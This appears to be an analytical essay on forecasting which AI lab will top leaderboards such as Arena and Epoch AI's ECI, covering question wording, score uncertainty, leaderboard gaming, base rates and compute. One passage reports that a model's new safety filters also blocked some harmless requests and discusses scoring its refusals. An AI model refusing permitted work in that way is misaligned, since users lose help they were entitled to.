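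Kalshi offers contracts on nine companies, and 商傳媒 reports that all nine pay nothing if any other company comes first. This was a real possibility in August, when the unlisted Abacus.AI was in fifth place with a score of 82.47 against the leader's 85.99. An eight-member panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If the panel was right, fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to 90.5 cents, and the usual correction, dividing each price by the total, would turn a true 36% chance into about 40%.

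Abacus.AI built its model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3. Under Polymarket's rules, the company that "owns" the leading model wins. That would probably be Abacus.AI, even though Moonshot did most of the work. A question about whether Chinese labs can build the best models would need a different rule.

Leaderboards also go offline, change web addresses and get corrected. If Arena is unavailable at the settlement time, Polymarket waits for it to return. If it never does, Polymarket uses another source, which the rules don't name. The December rules still give Arena's old web address. Kalshi ignores any revision to LiveBench after the deadline, which makes the result final but means traders could be paid on an error that LiveBench fixes an hour later.

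### Models that are not on sale

A question about "the best model" has to specify whether unreleased models count, because labs have stronger systems than the ones they sell. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

Even "released" needs a definition, because a lab may withdraw a model after announcing it. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls. On about 16 June, while customers could not use the model, ProPakistani (2026) reported that it had taken first place on ECI. A question about which model led ECI on 20 June could therefore have had a different answer from one about the best model available that day. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, with new safety filters that also blocked some harmless requests. That month, Arena rescored Claude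 Fable 5 on four of its boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

The safety measures also meant that testers had to choose how to score refusals. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when the model refused a flagged task, testers could count it as a failure or send the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Counting refusals as failures measures Claude Fable 5 alone, while switching models is closer to what a customer gets.

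For safety planners, the question has to include unreleased models, and Anthropic publishes some evidence about its own. abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a version of ECI that Anthropic has included in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, since Claude Mythos Preview. This version uses Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores may not match Epoch's. It also can't be used to rank rivals' unreleased models.

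One solution is to ask which lab *had* the strongest model on a given date and settle the question a year later, using whatever the labs have released or disclosed by then. The rules should also define when a model counts as existing, perhaps from when the lab's staff begin using it for their work. Some of these questions will never get a reliable answer, so the rules should allow them to be cancelled.

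### One prediction and several possible answers

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake "the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's front-end development ranking in July.

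The grade is defensible because the prediction did not require an overall ranking or a lasting lead. The forecasters did not grade generously in general, counting only two of their ten predictions that year as hits. They also noted that this result was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

But slightly different wording would have made the prediction wrong. A question about ECI would have resolved no, since Epoch AI had Kimi K3 at 157.3 on 1 September and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, a gap of more than four months of progress. A question about the front-end ranking in the last week of November would also have resolved no, because Kimi K3 had dropped to 23rd. Two forecasters could agree about everything Chinese labs were going to do and still give this prediction 15% and 60% because they read "a major leaderboard" differently.

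### How much a narrow lead means

At one point in the summer of 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a range of 158.43 to 170.30, and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, with a range of 158.16 to 169.22. The difference of 0.29 points is about eight days of progress at the ECI's recent pace.

A rough calculation puts the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was really better on what ECI measures at 52%. If these are 90% ranges and the errors are roughly normal, each range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are about 3.6 and 3.4 points. If the two errors are also independent, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of √(3.6² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points, which is far larger than the measured gap of 0.29.

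The errors are probably not independent, because both scores come from the same fit and rely on many of the same benchmarks. If the fit underestimates how hard one of those benchmarks is, both models' scores come out too low, and the mistake cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of r between the errors:

variance of the gap = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of the gap to 1.6 points and raises the chance to 57%, which is still close to a coin toss because the lead is so small. The correlation would matter much more for a lead of 3 points. The chance would then be 73% with independent errors and 97% with a correlation of 0.9, even though the two ranges would still mostly overlap. So two models are not necessarily level just because their ranges overlap. Epoch refits the index hundreds of times on resampled data, and the best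 test would be to count how often one model scores higher than the other in those refits.

Errors shared by *benchmarks* are more harmful. Suppose 40 benchmarks each measure the gap between two labs with an error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the average is off by about 0.5 points. If they have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because many of the benchmarks use a similar set-up that suits one lab's models, the average is off by about 1.7 points. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would barely reduce that error.

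Some evidence suggests that measurements of AI progress depend on few sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results on AI capabilities and their effects, and 52 of them (73%) came from a single METR programme. Costa warns that results with the same tasks and scoring methods can share errors and should not count as independent confirmations. The sample was selected for a particular analysis, so the 73% does not describe all AI testing. ECI uses more than 50 benchmarks, so it should have less of this problem, though it does not avoid it entirely.

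On Arena, small gaps mean even less to users. If two models score 1526 and 1522, the formula gives the first a 50.58% chance of winning a vote between them. After n direct votes, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 29,000 votes for the lead of 0.58 percentage points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, a test would detect the lead only half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 59,000 votes. Arena needs fewer direct votes than this because votes against other opponents also help.

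A trader can ignore most of this on the day before settlement, because the contract pays according to the displayed score, and a 4-point lead is unlikely to disappear overnight unless Arena adds a model or changes its method. But a customer who wants the better of the two models should treat them as equal.

### Changes in rank without changes in ability

A lab can raise its Arena score by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies do this, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

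Picking the highest-scoring of several versions raises a lab's score through luck alone. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, compared with about 4 points for the best of three. Fresh votes after the release should gradually remove this advantage. In practice the versions differ, so some of the gain is real, but it may reflect a better ability to please Arena's voters rather than better general ability.

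Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received about 30% combined. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The effect on Arena's live ranking may be smaller.

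Another finding was that Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Bradley–Terry scores are less reliable when models are retired, because the remaining models may have too few opponents in common, or may have been compared with those opponents when users were asking different kinds of questions.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this and accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its launch. Their main recommendations were to ban the withdrawal of scores and to set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

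Arena has since addressed parts of the problem. Since September 2025 it has marked scores as "preliminary" for models it tested anonymously, until enough people have voted after the release. It also filters out users with abnormal voting patterns. Its changelog lists no ban on withdrawing scores and no limit on private versions, so a forecaster should still expect some new models to lose a few points in the weeks after launch.

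Arena's improvements to its own measures can also move ranks, even when the models' capabilities haven't changed. In autumn 2026 it changed two of the signals it uses to judge agents. One had measured whether a model fixed its mistake after a user corrected it, and the other had measured whether it recovered from failed computer commands. Neither gave credit to a model that avoided the error in the first place. The new versions are better measures, but Arena said that many models shifted on the second signal.

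Saturation causes a different kind of instability. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the top five coding models differed by only 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but by 9.1 points on a test of scientific reasoning. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so 1.3 points is six or seven tasks. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a question that resolves in a year or more may be decided by a difference this small.

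Updating a benchmark keeps it useful but makes comparisons harder. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's time-horizon tests and found that gaps between models were about 1.2 times as large on the newer version, measured on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. Stretching the gaps evenly would not change the models' order, but it could change the answer to a question that requires a minimum lead.

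ECI can change its leader when Epoch updates the data, because new results for one model can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and so the scores of all the others. This seems to have happened to Claude Fable 5:

| When | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Anthropic |
| Later in the summer | 161.00 | 161.29 | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.48 | 161.71 | Anthropic |

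The June figures come from ProPakistani and the others from Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 topped the index in June, then fell behind for a time. The most likely cause is a refit, since Epoch AI says that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results. New test results for GPT-5.5 Pro could also explain part of the change. The answer to a question about who led in June could therefore depend on when someone checked the page.

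### A checklist for writing the question

A complete question might read, "Which company's model will have the highest unrounded score on Epoch AI's public ECI page at noon UTC on 30 June 2027, counting only models that any paying customer in the United States can use then?" The possible answers would include "another company" and "exact tie". The question writer would save a copy of the page at noon and ignore later refits.

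Before publishing a question or betting on one, a forecaster should check the following:

- Does the rule name the board, the category, the version and the settings, including style control?
- Does the score or the rank decide, does rounding matter, and what happens in a tie?
- Does the lab have to be first at one moment or at any time before the deadline, and in which time zone?
- Is there an answer for a company that is not on the list, and who gets the credit for a model built on another lab's work?
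- Do suspended models, limited releases, "preliminary" scores and unreleased models count?
- How does the measure treat refusals, fallback models and different levels of computing effort?
- Do later corrections count, and which source replaces the board if it closes or changes its method?
- Will the benchmark still separate the best models on the settlement date?
- Would two people who applied the rule to last month's rankings get the same answer?

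## How often the lead changes hands

Once a question has a clear rule, a forecaster can check how often the lead on that measure has changed. This frequency, called the base rate, gives a starting probability before the forecaster considers any news about a particular lab's next model. The best record is for ECI, where a model has typically held the lead for about seven weeks and a lab for much longer.

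### How long a model stays first

OpenAI's GPT-4 led ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it on 29 February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each stay in the lead runs from the day a model came out to the day a better one did. The count uses recent scores for the whole period, so it can differ from the public ranking at the time.

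In the scores behind the count, 15 stays in the lead after GPT-4's have ended. The shortest lasted 22 days, the median was 49 days and the mean was 52. The scores also show 16 leading models instead of 17. The missing model may be Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the old record on 5 February 2026, the same day as OpenAI's slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex. Including it as a stay of zero days would hardly change the median.

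Some new leaders won by very small margins. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took first place from GPT-5 by half a point. If a new model had to win by at least one point, the median time in first place would rise from 49 days to 65. The longer figure is the better starting point for forecasting questions that require a minimum margin.

### How long a lab stays first

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times". But in about half of those changes, a lab replaced its own model. The sequence of leading labs since late 2024 is much shorter than the sequence of models:

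| Leading lab on ECI | From | Until | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
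| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 1 September 2026 | 84 or more | Claude Fable 5 |

The models come from Epoch AI's September list of record-setters. That list dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, but o1's 98 days in the lead imply 25 March, when Google released an experimental version. Using the later date would move six days from Google to OpenAI.

The median length of the five finished stays in first place by a lab is 180 days, nearly four times the median for models. OpenAI led for 93% of the 635 days before Claude Fable 5 came out. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic had not led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model lost first place to o1-mini in September 2024, so Anthropic had gone 21 months without the lead.

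The date of Anthropic's return to the lead is less certain than the table suggests, because the scores used for the July count put GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead, probably after a refit. Bogaart and colleagues reported that seven newly added benchmarks were contributing to the index that month.

The lead has changed hands faster since the summer. OpenAI regained it in the autumn with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

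OpenAI has also repeatedly recovered after losing the ECI lead, which has happened at least six times since GPT-4. The first four times, it regained first place after 40, 84, 22 and 23 days. After losing the lead to Claude Fable 5, it regained it by the autumn of 2026. When Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November, OpenAI drew level in about two weeks.

### Arena's leaders

Leading models on Arena keep first place for about 35 days on average, according to Arena's analysis of leaders since mid-2023, which Smith summarised for the website Aigazine in early 2026. The analysis also found that most former leaders left the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven.

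Smith doesn't specify in the summary whether the 35-day average is a mean or a median. If leaders lose first place at a constant rate, a mean of 35 days implies that half of them lose it within 24 days, while a median of 35 days implies a mean of about 50 days, which is close to the ECI figure.

Labs can stay first for much longer on Arena too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the text ranking in first place in late March 2025. It held or shared first place most of the time until Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced it in November, although OpenAI's GPT-5 interrupted the run in August. On ECI, Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 22 days. A base rate from one measure can therefore be badly wrong for another, even for the same model in the same year.

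The scores that IT之家 published for 9 to 15 November 2026 give a rough history of this year. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, still had 1503 points. The only models above it were newer ones from Anthropic, Google and Meta:

| Model | Lab | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1526 ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1522 ±5 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 |
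| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 |

If these scores also held earlier in the year, Anthropic led the text ranking for at least four months, from February until Google's or Meta's new models arrived after Claude Fable 5 came out in June. This is approximate, because scores drift and Arena may have removed a model that once scored higher.

In that week Gemini 4 Carbon entered the ranking in first place, four points above Gemini 4 Argon, so the leading model changed but Google stayed in the lead. Anthropic's lead on the front-end ranking was similarly protected, because it held the top three places and a rival would have had to beat all three models to take the lead.

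Claude Opus 4.6 was still sixth on the text ranking after nine months, though Arena's analysis would suggest a faster fall for a former leader. The top scores have moved closer together. Gemini 4 Carbon is 23 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two.

### From a median stay to a survival curve

A median stay can be turned into a probability for any horizon by assuming that the leading model runs the same risk of losing first place every week. With a median of seven weeks, the chance that it is still first after t weeks, without a break, is:

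S(t) = 2^(−t/7)

This is about a 9% risk of losing first place each week. The chance of still being first is 67% after 4 weeks, 28% after 13 weeks and 8% after 26 weeks. That chance keeps falling towards zero because an old model rarely regains first place from a newer one.

A lab's chance falls more slowly, since the lab can replace its own leading model or return after losing the lead. Suppose there are three equally strong labs. Each time a new model takes first place, there is a 50% chance that it comes from the lab already leading and a 25% chance for each of the other two. The 50% roughly matches the ECI record. After n changes of model, the original lab leads with probability:

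1/3 + 2/3 × (1/4)ⁿ

This is 50% after one change and 37.5% after two. If changes arrive at the constant rate above, averaging over how many occur in t weeks gives:

L(t) = 1/3 + 2/3 × 2^(−0.75t/7)

The chance that the starting leader is in front is 83% after 4 weeks, 59% after 13 and 43% after 26. The 43% is made up of 28 percentage points from cases where the lab never lost the lead and 15 from cases where it lost the lead but was back in front at week 26. The chance eventually levels off at one third because, after enough changes, who led at the start no longer matters. If the labs were unequal, it would level off at a different value for each.

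Both curves can be checked against the ECI record by taking every day in it and asking whether the same model, or the same lab, was first 4, 13 and 26 weeks later:

| Horizon | Same model, constant rate | Same model, observed | Same lab, three equal labs | Same lab, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 67% | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| 13 weeks | 28% | 2% | 59% | 72% |
| 26 weeks | 8% | 0% | 43% | 68% |

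The observed figures for models cover the 15 finished stays, and those for labs run from September 2024 to September 2026.

The constant-rate curve overstates how long models stay in first place on average, because real stays vary less than it assumes. A constant rate with a median of 49 days implies a mean of 71, but the actual mean is 52, and no stay after GPT-4's reached 100 days. Labs release new models fairly regularly, so a model becomes more likely to lose the lead the longer it has held it. Twelve of the 15 models (80%) led for more than four weeks, compared with the curve's 67%, but of the eight that reached seven weeks, only three lasted another four. A forecast should therefore account for how long the current model has already led. The constant-rate curve is a reasonable first guess only when that is unknown.

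For labs, the observed figures are higher at long horizons because OpenAI was much stronger than the other two for most of the period. On days when OpenAI led, it also led 13 weeks later 78% of the time. On days when Google led, it never led four weeks later. The overall figure of 72% describes neither lab well, and applying it to Google in November 2025 would have greatly overstated Google's chance of keeping the lead.

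Forecasters should not carry OpenAI's 78% over unchanged to 2027 either. Anthropic led only at the very end of the period behind that figure, and the two labs were level on ECI in late November 2026. The equal-labs curve is probably a better starting point now, although a forecaster who expects Google to stay behind on ECI could assume two strong labs instead of three.

### Ranks that rarely change

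A forecaster can be much more confident about which group of labs will lead than about which individual lab will. Every model that led ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Epoch measures the gap on a given day as the time since the best American score was last at or below that day's best Chinese score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

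Applied to newer scores, the same method gives a gap of about seven months on 15 July 2026. The best Chinese model on ECI that day was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6, a level the American frontier had passed on 11 December 2025. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. It then grew by a day each day, as it always does until a Chinese model sets a new record. Forecasters who quote only the gap at the newest Chinese release will therefore tend to understate the usual gap.

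The United States still led in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on ECI. IT之家 reported that in mid-November the best Chinese model on Arena's text ranking was Kimi K3, in 20th place and 39 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. By Arena's formula, a gap of that size means the leader would win only about 56% of votes between the two.

The order between the groups is stable because the gap between them is large compared with the gain from a single release. The gap is seven months, or about eight ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year. Since late 2024, the median record has beaten the previous one by 2.2 points. A lab two points behind can take first place with one ordinary release, but a lab eight points behind needs either almost four such releases while the leaders make no progress, or one exceptionally large gain.

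None of the 18 leading models from GPT-4 onwards was Chinese, but that doesn't mean the chance of a Chinese lead is zero. If each had independently had a 15% chance of being Chinese, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The size of the gap between Chinese models and the leader is a better reason than this count for using a figure much lower than 15% over the next few months.

The order is also less stable on narrower measures, where a lab that specialises can lead while it is months behind overall. Kimi K3 led the front-end ranking in July, but by mid-November the best Chinese model there was Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place.

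Open-weight models trail closed models by a similar amount. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, was about seven months behind the ECI frontier by the same method. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

This evidence partly overlaps with the evidence for the US–China gap, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. One exception is Qwen3.7-Max, which was available only through Alibaba's paid service. The true gap between open and closed models may be wider than the scores show. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

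Among American labs, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led ECI since GPT-4 came out. xAI came closest to joining them in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 146.9 and OpenAI's o3-pro led with 147.5. A year later xAI was further behind, with Grok 4.5 at 153.9 and the leader above 162. A forecast for ECI should leave a few per cent probability that a lab outside these three leads, and more if the horizon is long enough for such labs to release several models.

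### Small samples and changing conditions

Fifteen finished stays are too few to measure the median precisely. If the stays are independent draws from an unchanging process, a 95% range for the true median runs from about 34 to 61 days. With the constant-rate formula, this range implies a 16% to 36% chance that a model is still first after 13 weeks. There is even less evidence for labs, because the hundreds of days behind the table's percentages come from only six stays, three of them OpenAI's.

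Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI frontier to April 2024, weeks after GPT-4 lost first place, so GPT-4's year at the top came during a slower period. Including it raises the mean stay at the top from 52 days to 71 but the median only from 49 to 52, which is a good reason to use the median. It would still be wrong to rule out a year-long lead, since GPT-4 had one.

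Stays in the lead may have become shorter since then. The six models that took the lead between February and December 2024 held it for 65 days on average, and the nine that followed held it for 44. But these are few cases, and the three long stays by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1 account for the whole difference.

The Decoder noted this summer that the jumps between leaders were coming faster but getting smaller. Claude Fable 5.2 has since broken that pattern by scoring about eight points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI caught up in about two weeks, even though eight points is about seven months of progress at the recent trend and a forecaster could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stay ahead into 2027.

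## Judging what each lab will release next

Forecasters who rely on base rates treat every release as average, but GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by eight points on ECI, while the median new record since late 2024 has beaten the old one by 2.2. A forecaster who had predicted that jump would have done much better than any survival curve. Before a model comes out, outsiders know roughly how much computing power the lab has, how often it releases models and what its models tend to be good at. These facts help separate the few strongest labs from the rest, but they are much less useful for ranking those few.

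### What makes one model better than another

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes. The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

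ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

On the left, y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the logarithm turns it into log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.4 and 90% has 2.2. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, the starting level for a small developer in the first period.
- β·log₁₀(c), the effect of training compute c. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%.
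- δₜ, shared progress, meaning what developers in general gained over time without using more compute. By the last period, this was worth as much as multiplying compute by 7.5.
- νⱼ, the company effect or "secret sauce", meaning how much better company j does than small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- εᵢ, whatever is left over for model i, including tuning, specialisation and luck.

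Mertens and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores each term explains across all 809 models, across the 122 from ten major developers, and across the larger and smaller halves of those 122.

| Source of the difference | Share of variation in scores |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% for all models, 45% for major developers |
| Shared progress | 3–10% |
| Company effect | 14–34% |
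| Model-specific factors | 32–47% |

The last row is discouraging for a forecaster, because a third to a half of the variation is specific to the individual model and would remain unexplained even if the lab, the date and the compute were known. The equation also gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so a lab's new discovery counts as model-specific. After allowing for developer and date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile gets as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times more.

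### Why compute explains the frontier but not the order

At the frontier, compute matters far more. The best model's score rose from 30% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the company effect 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

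That result comes from comparing models whose compute differs by a factor of about 5,000, whereas labs competing in the same month are much closer in compute. Similarly, age explains most of the differences in height among all the children in a school, but very little within one class.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five labs used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By these estimates, OpenAI had the most, but less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, which ranked fifth.

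By a rough calculation, that advantage is small. Suppose the labs have equal company effects and each puts the same share of its compute into its next model. If model-specific efficiency follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a standard deviation of log₁₀(41)/2.56, or 0.63. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.63, or 0.89. A lab with R times its rival's compute has the better model with probability Φ(log₁₀(R)/0.89), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

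The 41-fold spread includes small and experimental models, so it is probably too wide for flagships. The last column of the table uses an invented 5-fold spread instead.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (million H100s) | 90% range | Chance that OpenAI's next model is better, 41-fold spread | Same, 5-fold spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 52% | 54% |
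| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 57% | 67% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 61% | 74% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 69% | 88% |

A lab would need about 14 times its rival's compute to have a 90% chance of having the better model with the wider spread, and about three times with the narrower one. None of the top three labs has that large an advantage over the other two.

A reliable estimate of each company's secret sauce would help, but the study doesn't provide one for these labs. In the full sample, the company effects are 0.89 for xAI, 0.81 for OpenAI, 0.74 for Anthropic and 0.63 for Google. The standard errors for the first three are nearly as large as the effects. Some of that error is probably common to all three, so the comparison between them may be a bit more reliable than the standard errors make it look. But when Mertens and colleagues limited the sample to the major developers,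 Google moved from last of the four to first.

The data are also old for this field, ending in March 2025. They leave out reasoning models because nobody had figures for the compute those models use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though that was still the largest factor. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, the size and training data are estimates from a single website, LifeArchitect.ai. The main finding holds without that website's figures. It also holds on a second benchmark, MATH Level 5, but the model-specific spread there was even wider, at 186-fold, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one coefficient.

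### How good the compute figures are

Epoch AI is fairly sure that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but much less sure that OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind. If we treat Epoch's uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more.

The estimates differ a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computers, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters as much. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Cheaper chips or a late burst of growth at Anthropic could explain why the spending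 ratio is lower than the power ratio.

How a lab divides its compute also matters. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, while most of Anthropic's spending went on research and training. If those shares apply to their year-end fleets, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100s for research and Anthropic had at least 600,000.

Google's next release is the hardest to predict because the company can move chips between its lab and its other businesses. It owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, roughly three times what DeepMind was using. Some of the rest goes to cloud customers, including Anthropic.

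A year-end figure also goes out of date fast. Epoch AI counts 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips shipped through Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in that quarter, while OpenAI's was growing about threefold a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, so Anthropic's annualized spending is now around 80% of OpenAI's budget. SpaceXAI's parent company has started renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

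Some analysts start with the labs' finances, since money buys compute. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut, while OpenAI has much larger losses and no similar access to public investors. About a week earlier, Parekh had also described a contest between two labs, but named Anthropic and OpenAI.

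In the MIT equation, doubling a model's compute raises a score of 80% only to about 83.5%, a much smaller gain than Pejic's assumption that "cash often translates linearly to model quality" would suggest. A financial advantage of 50% should therefore have little effect on a forecast for next month. It should matter more in a forecast for two or three years ahead, because a lab that can't pay for new data centres could fall several-fold behind in compute over that time.

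### When the next model will arrive

A lab usually needs a new model to take the lead, so a forecaster should first estimate whether it will release one before the settlement date. The changelog of Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Last winter, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex only 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro. A gap of 56 to 75 days after GPT-6.2 Astra would put OpenAI's next flagship between 12 and 31 January 2027. A question that settles on 31 December will therefore probably involve OpenAI's present models, and one that settles on 31 March will probably involve at least one new model.

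Anthropic has been faster, partly because it has two lines of strong models. Between 9 June and 11 November it released Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, an average of one every 39 days. Either line can be the stronger one. In the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* had Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 was ahead of Opus 5.5. A forecaster who tracked only the Fable models would have counted three chances for Anthropic to improve instead of five.

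The time between a lab's releases doesn't indicate how large the next improvement will be. On 27 October, Gemini 4 Argon, then Google's best model, stood at 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By the end of the following week, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60 and taken first place, as Souissi reported. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two on its predecessor. Recent releases have therefore added between two and ten points, while the gap between first and second place is about three.

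### Signs of a coming release

Technical details can show how ambitious a model is. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 4 was in training on 8 November and would use 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. Even if Alibaba trained that version on 40 trillion tokens (an invented but generous figure), the rule of thumb gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The MIT data list GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁷. This version of Qwen 4 is therefore unlikely to take first place on a broad index, though it may well be very good for its size. Second-hand reports like this article can also be out of date. It still had Opus 5.5 in the lead on 10 November, when Gemini 4 Carbon had already passed it.

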